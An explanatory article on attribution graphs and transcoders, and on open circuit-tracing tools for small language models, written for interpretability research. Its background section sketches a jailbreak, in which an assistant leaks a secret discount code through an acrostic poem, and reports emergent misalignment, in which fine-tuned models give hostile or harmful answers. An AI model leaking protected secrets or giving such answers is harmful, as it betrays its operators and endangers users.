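# Attribution graphs from open transcoders: tracing misbehavior in small language models

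## Background: features, transcoders and the misbehaviors to be traced

An attribution graph maps how a language model's internal features combine to produce its next word on one prompt. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that is active on few inputs and often has a readable meaning, such as "Polish surname" or "Spanish text". The graphs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings. Anthropic introduced them in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. Neither model's weights are public, but since May 2025 anyone has been able to draw such graphs for small open models with a free library that *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes.

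Attribution graphs interest safety researchers because they may show why a model complied with a request it should have refused, or why it made up a fact. How much a graph shows depends on the transcoders, the auxiliary networks that supply its features. Anything the transcoders fail to reproduce appears in the graph as error nodes, which have no interpretation.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("kowski" is one token in GPT-2). It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The residual stream is the vector that the model carries from one layer to the next at each token position.

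Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron). Attention brings information from earlier token positions to the current one, and the attention pattern is the set of weights that fixes how much comes from where. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, which are the neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out the normalization steps that rescale the vector along the way, one layer computes

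$$x_{mid} = x_{pre} + \text{attention}(x_{pre}, \text{earlier positions})$$

$$x_{next} = x_{mid} + \text{MLP}(x_{mid})$$

Tracing is possible because each part of the model adds its output to the residual stream. The vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier parts, so a researcher can work out how much of a later part's input came from any one earlier part.

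After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The model gave "Austin" a probability of 44% and "not" a probability of 8%. An attribution graph starts from the logits of tokens like these and works backwards.

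### From neurons to sparse dictionaries

Neurons are difficult units to trace because most of them are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept across many of them. Neurons also often have nonzero values, which makes it hard to decide when one is active.

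A sparse dictionary is an auxiliary network that converts this tangled activity into a longer list of features, of which only a few are active at once. Hanna and colleagues give its two steps as

$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$$

$$h' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Here $h$ is a vector from a fixed place in the model. The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ has one row per feature, and how well $h$ matches a feature's row determines how active that feature is. The function $f$ removes negative values; one common version, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest activations. The resulting vector $z$ often has at least 32 times as many entries as $h$, nearly all of them zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ is one feature's output direction, and the output $h'$ is the sum of those directions, each scaled by its feature's activation, plus the constant $b_{dec}$.

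Researchers label a feature by running the dictionary over a large body of text and reading the passages where the feature is most active. These labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues could check theirs exactly for two-digit addition, because they could try every possible input. They had labeled one feature as sums ending in 5, but it stood for the narrower case of adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Labels such as "harmful request" can't be checked this way, and the group expected its mistakes there to be worse.

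Training a dictionary means balancing two aims. A typical loss function is

$$\|y - h'\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

where $y$ is the vector that the dictionary should produce. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity in $z$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily. With a large $\lambda$ few features are active and a person can read them, but $h'$ drifts away from $y$. A small $\lambda$ gives a closer copy with more features to read. To see what the remaining error costs, researchers put the dictionary's output into the running model in place of the true vector and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text.

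### Why transcoders suit circuit tracing

The best-known sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose target $y$ is its own input, so it re-describes a state of the model. A transcoder uses the same two equations, but its input is the input of an MLP and its target is that MLP's output, which means it approximates the computation the MLP performs.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) gave the idea, which others had already suggested, its first thorough test in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They argue that an experiment on one sentence may show that a feature before an MLP helps cause a feature after it, but only for that sentence, because the path between them runs through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Suppose that an SAE finds a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP, and that this feature helps cause some later feature on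 one sentence. On another sentence, an English surname might activate the later feature just as well, or a Polish surname might fail to.

With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $i'$ in a later layer, at the same token, becomes a simple product:

$$z_i(x) \cdot (f_{dec}^{\,i} \cdot f_{enc}^{\,i'})$$

The factor $z_i(x)$ is the earlier feature's activation on the current input. The bracket is the dot product of the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later feature reads, and it is the same for every input. If the activation is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, the earlier feature adds 1.5 to the later feature's input. Contributions from other token positions pass through attention, and the method takes the attention pattern as given.

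Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small in "blind" case studies, in which they had to work out what a feature responds to without seeing the text. They traced one feature in the ninth layer back to features for semicolons, years, an opening parenthesis and surnames, and guessed that it marks semicolons inside citations. When they looked at the text, the examples that activated the feature most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

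The same paper compared transcoders with SAEs on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind rating of 50 features of each kind, raters could interpret about as many transcoder features (41) as SAE features (38). At equal sparsity, the transcoders disturbed the model's predictions no more than the SAEs did, and sometimes less. This second result calls for some caution because the team tuned the learning rate on transcoders and reused it for the SAEs. The paper also notes that the transcoders' approximation error may hide something important, and that the method does not explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens.

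### Per-layer, cross-layer and skip transcoders

The transcoders in the 2024 paper are per-layer transcoders (PLTs). Each predicts the output of one MLP from that MLP's input, so a model with 26 layers needs 26 of them. Their drawback is that graphs built from them can repeat information across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that a per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each passing the same information to the next.

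A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens such chains. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and write to that layer's MLP output and to those of all later layers. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is then a sum over that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. In the Copenhagen case, the seven steps collapsed into features at layer 1. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs.

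Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can mislead, because the CLT graph doesn't show when the model really does pass a signal from layer to layer. A CLT also needs more decoder parameters for the same number of features. The increase is a factor of about half the number of layers in the model, or roughly 13 for a model with 26 layers.

The skip transcoder attacks reconstruction error more directly. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added to a per-layer transcoder a linear path that bypasses the features:

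$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

They reason that an MLP transforms its input along many dimensions at once, which a few dozen active features cannot match. The linear path handles this broad transformation, so the features only have to learn the rest. In Pythia 160M, a small research model, an SAE with 32 active features raised the prediction loss by 1.10%, a plain transcoder by 1.23% and a skip transcoder by 0.73%. The increases for the SAE and the skip transcoder were 1.60% and 0.53% on Gemma 2 2B, and 1.50% and 1.00% on Llama 3.2 1B. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) concentrates on skip transcoders for this reason.

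The Pythia result is less favorable to plain transcoders than the 2024 comparison was. Skip transcoders have lower error, but the matrix $W_{skip}$ contains no features that anyone could label, and Paulo and colleagues left its interpretation to later work. They also ran no circuit analysis, so their results show that skip transcoders imitate the MLP better, but not whether they improve the graphs.

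### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model is trained to continue text from a very large collection. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, which produces an instruction-tuned model. *Desired behaviors*, an article on ethics in machine learning, quotes OpenAI researchers as saying that "predicting the next token on a webpage from the internet" is a different aim from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

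Whether a model is a base model or an instruction-tuned one affects which misbehaviors a graph can trace. A base model has not been trained to refuse requests, so it makes little sense to ask why it failed to refuse one. Experiments on fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialized dataset) also mostly start from instruction-tuned models. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) justifies this choice on the grounds that people adapt these models in practice.

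### Three misbehaviors

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an instruction-tuned model to do something it would refuse if asked plainly. For example, a shop's AI assistant is told to keep a discount code secret. It refuses when a customer asks for the code, but complies when the customer asks for a poem whose lines begin with the code's letters. That compliance is the misbehavior to trace. Other jailbreak attempts disguise the wording of the request. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, and almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

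A hallucination is a false claim that sounds plausible. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July ("03-07" in the requested day-month format), 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as the true date is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues explain such errors statistically. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model cannot work it out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Later training often fails to stop these errors because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises the score. Wrong answers are also hard to recognize from their wording. In *Wrong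 with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The statistical account explains why models guess, but it does not identify the internal steps behind a particular wrong date, which a graph might show.

The third misbehavior, called emergent misalignment, appears after fine-tuning. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code; the original model gave no such answers. A mild example would be a model that is fine-tuned on reckless advice about extreme sports and then tells someone who asks about savings to spend everything on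 lottery tickets.

Unlike a jailbreak, emergent misalignment occurs when the user asks for nothing improper. Betley and colleagues found that their models fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models fine-tuned to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers also produced the effect in a base model, so it does not require instruction tuning.

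### Why the models are small

Most of the open work uses models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial systems, partly because larger models take more computing to study. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-center processor from Nvidia. They estimate 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with 5 million features and three times as much training text. Drawing the graphs takes much less computing. For Gemma 2 2B, it needs about 15 GB of graphics memory, which Google's free Colab service provides.

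The method also requires open weights, because a researcher has to read and change the model's internal activity. With open weights, other researchers can check the result by loading the same model and transcoders, drawing the graph for the same prompt and repeating the intervention. To intervene, they set chosen features to new values and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Small models do show emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. The three resulting models gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts between 27% and 35% of the time. According to work that Betley and colleagues review, the rate of misaligned answers rises with model size in the Qwen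 and Llama families, but not in Gemma. A mechanism found in a 2-billion-parameter model may therefore be weaker than its counterpart in a large model, or work differently.

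## March 2025: how an attribution graph is built and scored

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues introduce their method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which uses an invented name. Their 18-layer research model completes the acronym with "DAG". A graph for this prompt should show which words supplied the letters and which features turned them into an acronym.

Dunefsky and colleagues had traced transcoder features backwards through GPT-2 small. Ameisen and colleagues kept the core of that method, extended it to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and added error nodes. Hanna and colleagues built the new algorithm into *circuit-tracer*, which uses the same steps to build graphs of small open models.

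### The local replacement model

The first step is to run the model on the prompt and record its internal activity, including the input and output of every MLP. The transcoders then use the recorded inputs to compute the active features at each token position and a reconstruction of each MLP's output.

The simplest next step would be to replace the MLPs with the reconstructions and run the model. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model. With their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by keeping only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, an account of the replacement model can't explain the original's answer when the two differ.

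The mismatch arises partly because errors build up. This CLT had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and every layer after the first receives input already changed by earlier errors. The CLT was also trained only on the original model's activations, so its training didn't include inputs changed in this way.

The method therefore adds back whatever the transcoder missed on this prompt. At each layer and token position, the error term is

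$$e = y - \hat{y}$$

where $y$ is the MLP's true output and $\hat{y}$ is the reconstruction. The local replacement model uses $\hat{y} + e$ in place of the MLP. If one entry of the true output is 10 and the reconstruction gives 7, the error term supplies the other 3.

Since $\hat{y} + e$ equals $y$ by definition, every later layer receives exactly what it received in the original run, and the logits are unchanged. This is true even for a transcoder that always returns zero. Its error term would equal the whole MLP output, and the local replacement model would still answer "DAG" with the same probability as the original model. An exact match in the output is therefore no evidence that the features explain anything. The useful measure is how much of the answer comes through features and how much through error terms.

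The match also holds for only one prompt because the error terms are specific to the input, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The transcoder's errors would be different on another prompt, but the local replacement model keeps the old error terms as constants. Ameisen and colleagues compare this model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a function at one point but can be inaccurate elsewhere.

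### Freezing attention and normalization

Replacing the MLPs removes one obstacle to tracing, but attention and normalization are still nonlinear. An attention head copies information linearly but computes its attention pattern nonlinearly. Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its size, so doubling the vector does not double the result.

The method treats the attention patterns and normalization denominators from the original run as constants. With these values fixed, attention heads and normalization steps only multiply and add.

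The only nonlinear step left is the activation function inside each transcoder, which sets low values to zero. The number that enters this function is the feature's pre-activation. It is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, apart from any constant bias:

$$h_t = \sum_s E_{s \to t}$$

Here $h_t$ is the pre-activation of the target feature $t$, and the edge weight $E_{s \to t}$ is the contribution of an earlier node $s$. The contributions sum exactly to the pre-activation, so a feature with contributions of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3 has a pre-activation of 1.4.

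### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node. A token node holds the starting vector of one input token. A feature node stands for one feature at one token position, so a feature active at two positions gives two nodes. An error node holds the error term for one layer at one position, so a 12-token prompt in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, gives 312 error nodes.

A logit node stands for a possible next token. By default, *circuit-tracer* includes the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens. Hanna and colleagues also let users trace other quantities, such as the difference between two logits, which is useful for studying why a model preferred one answer to another.

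The weight of an edge from a feature is the feature's activation multiplied by a linear weight:

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell}\, r_t$$

In the second line, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the direction that feature $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $r_t$ is the direction that feature $t$ reads. The sum runs over the layers between the two features and has a single term for a PLT feature.

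The matrix $J_{\ell}$ maps a vector from where $s$ writes to where $t$ reads, summing over every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The vector is unchanged as it moves along the residual stream, but each attention head on a route multiplies it by the attention weight and by a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies.

Suppose a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 3, and one attention head at the last position attends to "Digital" with a weight of 0.5. If the copied vector has a dot product of 0.4 with the direction that a later feature reads, the contribution through this head is 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. For two features at the same position with no attention between them, the calculation reduces to the simple product that Dunefsky and colleagues used.

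Working through every pair of nodes in this way would be slow, because about a hundred features are active at each position. The method instead uses backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients when a model is trained. Hanna and Ameisen describe the steps:

1. Choose a target node and place its reading direction at the point where it reads the residual stream.
2. Run one backward pass through the frozen model, which gives a gradient at every earlier point.
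3. Take the dot product of that gradient with what each earlier node writes. For a feature this is its output direction times its activation, for a token its starting vector, and for an error node its error term.

One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so the method runs a separate pass for each target. When the target is a token's logit, its reading direction is the vector that the model uses to score that token, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes anything that would raise all logits equally, because that would not change the probabilities.

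The backward pass stops at feature activations, so each edge measures only the direct effect of one node on another. Indirect effects appear as paths with several edges. To limit the graph's size, Hanna and Ameisen trace back from at most the 7,500 most influential feature nodes. Building a graph took them seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

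These edge weights are exact, but only for the local replacement model with its attention patterns and denominators held constant. Earlier methods estimated edge weights with cruder gradient approximations, or switched features off one at a time, which took much more compute.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The method uses the size and direction of each error term to calculate its effect on later nodes. It doesn't identify what produced the error, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches an error node. In the real model, earlier layers and tokens caused the missing part of the MLP's output, but the graph omits those causes.

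### Influence over all paths

A node's direct edge to the logit may be a poor measure of how much the node matters. In the acronym graph, features for "Analytics" affect the answer mostly through other features, which promote an "A" in the right place and then "DA" and "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank nodes by adding up the strength of every path from each node to the logit.

They first replace each edge weight with its absolute value and divide it by the total for its target, so that the edges into each node sum to 1. Call the resulting table of shares $M$, with one row per target and one column per source. Then $M$ holds the strengths of all one-step paths, $M^2$ those of all two-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

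$$P = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because paths in the graph only run forwards. The form on the right gives the same result with one matrix inversion. If the graph has several logit nodes, the calculation weights each by its probability.

For example, in a small invented graph, the logit receives 0.5 from feature B, 0.3 from feature A and 0.2 from an error node. Feature B receives 0.6 from feature A and 0.4 from a second error node. Feature A receives 1.0 from one input token.

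| Node | Strength of its paths to the logit | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature A | 0.3 directly, plus 0.6 × 0.5 through B | 0.6 |
| Input token | 1.0 × 0.6 through A | 0.6 |
| Error node feeding the logit | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Error node feeding B | 0.4 × 0.5 through B | 0.2 |

Feature A has a weaker direct edge than feature B but more influence overall, because it also acts through B. One error node has an edge of 0.4 and the other an edge of 0.2, but they have equal influence because the first reaches the logit only through B.

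Taking absolute values makes the shares easy to add up, but it hides whether a node supported or opposed the output. If a feature receives +5 from one node and −4 from another, its pre-activation is 1, and the two nodes get influence shares of 56% and 44%. A node with high influence on "DAG" may therefore have pushed against "DAG", and an analyst has to check the signed edges to tell.

### The replacement score and the completeness score

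Both scores compare the influence of error nodes with that of the rest of the graph. The replacement score is the share of influence on the logit that the graph can trace all the way back to input tokens:

$$R = \frac{\text{influence of tokens}}{\text{influence of tokens} + \text{influence of error nodes}}$$

In the small graph this is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.60. The replacement score is the probability that a random walk backwards from the logit ends at a token. At each step, the walk chooses an incoming edge with a probability equal to its share. Every walk ends at a token or an error node, because only those nodes have no inputs.

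The completeness score looks at the inputs of each node separately. It takes the share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens, and averages these shares with each node weighted by its influence on the logit:

$$C = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

Here $I_t$ is the influence of node $t$, with the logit itself counting as 1, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of the node's input that comes from error nodes. The logit has an explained share of 0.8, feature B of 0.6 and feature A of 1.0. The score is

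$$C = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 1.0}{1 + 0.5 + 0.6} = \frac{1.7}{2.1} \approx 0.81$$

This average covers only nodes that receive edges. A program could also include tokens and error nodes, which receive none, and treat their inputs as fully explained. The same graph's completeness score would then be 2.7 / 3.1, or about 0.87, while its replacement score would stay at 0.60. Published definitions leave it unclear whether to include these nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes completeness in terms of "each node's input edges", while *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) refers to incoming edges to "all nodes". Completeness scores are therefore safe to compare only when the same code produced them.

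More importantly, the two scores can also differ because only the replacement score compounds errors along a chain. If every node in a chain receives 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error node, the completeness score is 0.80 however long the chain is. The replacement score loses a fifth of the remaining influence at each step, so it is 0.64 for two steps and 0.41 for four.

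Ameisen and colleagues published scores that fit this pattern. For a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", they compared a CLT and a set of PLTs with 10 million features each:

| Transcoders | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs explain individual steps almost equally well, but far less of the PLT graph leads back to the prompt. This is likely because PLTs tend to repeat the same information over several layers, which makes the paths longer. On their wider set of 260 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also found that switching from PLTs to CLTs gave the largest improvement. Adding features helped too, with diminishing returns.

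The replacement score is the more demanding test for tracing misbehavior, because an analyst who asks why a model complied with a request must trace the answer back to particular words in the prompt. With a replacement score of 0.37, 63% of the influence on the answer starts at error nodes. The completeness score is more useful for judging a single step, such as which features activated a refusal feature.

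Prompt length also affects the scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* found that both scores rose with conversation length in 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, but did not explain why. The graph for a long prompt may therefore score higher than the graph for a short one without being a better explanation. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a library for training CLTs, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for small open models, but these figures come from other models and prompts.

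Neither score measures whether a person can understand the features. A transcoder with many active features may leave little error and score well, even if nobody can label them. Ameisen and colleagues treat interpretability as a separate question and still rely heavily on human judgment to answer it.

### Pruning and grouping

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so a pruning algorithm removes the nodes and edges with the least influence. It first ranks the nodes by their influence on the logits and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total. These default thresholds, which Ameisen and colleagues chose by hand, typically leave a tenth of the nodes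 and about one edge in 500.

In the small graph, the influences add up to 2.1. Feature A, the token and feature B together account for 1.7 of this, or 81%. A drawing with only these three nodes would leave out both error nodes, so it would not show that 40% of the influence on the logit starts at them.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem in their scores by counting every pruned node as error. For another acronym prompt, they report what happens as pruning becomes stricter:

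| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read but lowers its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. Anyone reporting a score therefore needs to state whether it was calculated before or after pruning.

Even 55 nodes are a lot to interpret, and many of them play similar roles. In the "DAG" graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, it only matters that the word begins with "D", so the analyst merges them into one supernode. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

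Grouping is necessary partly because features are often narrower than the concept an analyst has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A supernode labeled "say 'during'" would contain different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism found on one prompt also operates on another.

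The simplified diagrams in papers usually show only a few supernodes from the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score these diagrams, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a math problem. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* does score its grouped version, but counts only the influence that passes through grouped features, so its scores are a stricter measure than those for a full graph.

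### Testing a graph by intervention

A graph describes the local replacement model, which may produce the same output as the real model through a different mechanism. Researchers therefore treat the graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by intervening in the real model.

A CLT feature is awkward to change because it writes to many layers. Adding its direction at every layer could count the same effect twice, since activity at one layer may cause activity at the next. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate the changed MLP outputs once, and hold the MLPs in that range to those values. The rest of the model then runs from the last layer of the range. The default in *circuit-tracer* is iterative patching, which recalculates the features layer by layer. It captures more of the indirect effects, but errors can build up.

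Some successful predictions don't count as evidence for an attribution graph. Suppose the graph shows feature A activating feature B, B activating C, and C raising the probability of a token. If a researcher suppresses A, B will almost certainly fall, because the experiment repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge between them. To test the graph, the researcher has to check whether C and the token's probability fall as well. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, regard effects on the model's output as the most important check.

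One test used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" features to features that promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model represents the state in an intermediate step, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not explain the change to California's capital.

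Ameisen and colleagues got a less tidy result for the sum 36 + 59. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and left the rough size unchanged. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the separation between last digit and rough size, but not such an exact account of what happens on each path.

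The same team also switched off every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much downstream features changed. The influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean the same order. Influence on the logit also predicted the effect on the model's output better than direct edges or activations did. The summed paths are therefore a reasonable guide to which features matter, at least for the 18-layer model.

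Predictions about the size of an effect were much less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects on later layers. One layer after the change, the effects had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). Over more layers, the directions became less similar and the sizes differed greatly. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization is the cause, since the denominators in the original model change when the vectors grow. Results for PLTs were broadly similar. Predictions about the next few layers are therefore more reliable than predictions about a long chain of layers.

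Some choices in the experiments also made a positive result more likely. Ameisen and colleagues often tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero often didn't change the answer, so they set features to negative multiples of their original values. In the acronym case, multiplying the only feature in the "say _A" group by −1 had little effect on the answer, and a larger effect required a factor of −5. They think these larger changes are needed because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They describe the resulting validation as very coarse. It shows that a group of features can move the output in the predicted direction, but not how much the group contributed on the original run.

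### What frozen attention hides

The graph for "DAG" gives the word "National" almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where the model attends, which the graph leaves out. The graph shows what information moved between token positions but not why the model moved it.

An attribution graph sometimes omits the step that explains the model's answer. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and its graph traces the answer back to the earlier "Sally". This is correct but doesn't show how the model chose that word. Research on simpler models suggests that certain attention heads find a word that followed "Aunt" earlier in the text and copy it. This search happens in the attention pattern, so the graph doesn't include it.

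A multiple-choice question gave a similar result. The researchers asked in what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, and the model answered "B". The graph traced this answer to features active on the text after "(B)", but it did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The researchers searched manually and found three features that seem to mark the correct option. Interventions confirmed that these features play a crucial role, but the researchers could only guess how they direct attention to the right letter.

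A graph can score well and still have this problem, because the replacement and completeness scores only measure influence within the frozen model. A graph could trace all of its influence to input tokens and still miss the decisive step. The intervention experiments would not reveal the missing step either, because Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed there too. Freezing is still a useful simplification when the relevant computation happens in the MLPs, and it makes the edge weights exact. Later methods add nodes for attention, and Neuronpedia, a website where users can draw graphs without writing code, now offers such graphs for one Qwen3 model.

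### How often the graphs gave an answer

The graphs also show only active features by default, but a model sometimes gives an answer because a feature stayed inactive. In the hallucination study on Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features that would otherwise make the model decline to answer. An analyst who already suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph. Otherwise, the best approach so far is to compare two similar prompts and look for features that are active on only one of them.

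Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the figure is hard to quantify precisely, and it rests on their own judgment of what counts as satisfying. The paper's case studies all come from the successful quarter, and they say that even in these cases the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

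That estimate comes from a CLT with 30 million features, made by a company with full access to the model and its training data. At that size the average reconstruction error was still 21.7%. The two CLTs that Hanna and colleagues list for Gemma 2 2B have 426,000 and 2.5 million features.

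## May 2025 to April 2026: the open tools and the transcoders for small models

After Anthropic published its method in March 2025, outside researchers had no public code for it. Several libraries could train sparse dictionaries, but Hanna and colleagues knew of only one that could assemble features into circuits. Earlier work required a dataset of prompts for each analysis. Open projects had not covered models with more than 2 billion parameters.

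Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, members of the Anthropic Fellows program, wrote *circuit-tracer* to fill this gap. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, two developers of the original method, mentored them. The library became public on 29 May 2025 with Anthropic's post *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which presented first results for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The library can draw a graph from a single prompt, and its developers tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

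### Releases

Decode Research, the organization behind Neuronpedia, built a web interface for the library. A user types in a prompt and gets a graph a few seconds later. Lin (2025) reports in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had made almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June. At that point the site could draw graphs only for Gemma 2 2B, but researchers could upload graphs made with other models or code. The site also hosts Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A graph's web address stores the nodes an analyst has selected and the groups they belong to, so a colleague who opens the link sees the same annotated circuit.

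Version 0.2.0 followed in August 2025 and added support for CLTs. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced it together with open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Neuronpedia users could now also draw graphs for Qwen3 4B and run interventions from the graph for Gemma 2 2B. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, released separate code for training CLTs on modest hardware.

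Version 0.3.0, released in January 2026, added support for Google's Gemma 3 models and fixed the error nodes. Gemma 3 requires the NNSight backend instead of the default, TransformerLens. A backend is the software layer through which the library reads and changes a model's activity. TransformerLens works only with models that someone has reimplemented for it. NNSight handles most models on the hosting site Hugging Face, but it is slower and uses more memory, and Hanna and colleagues still describe it as experimental in the documentation for version 0.5.0.

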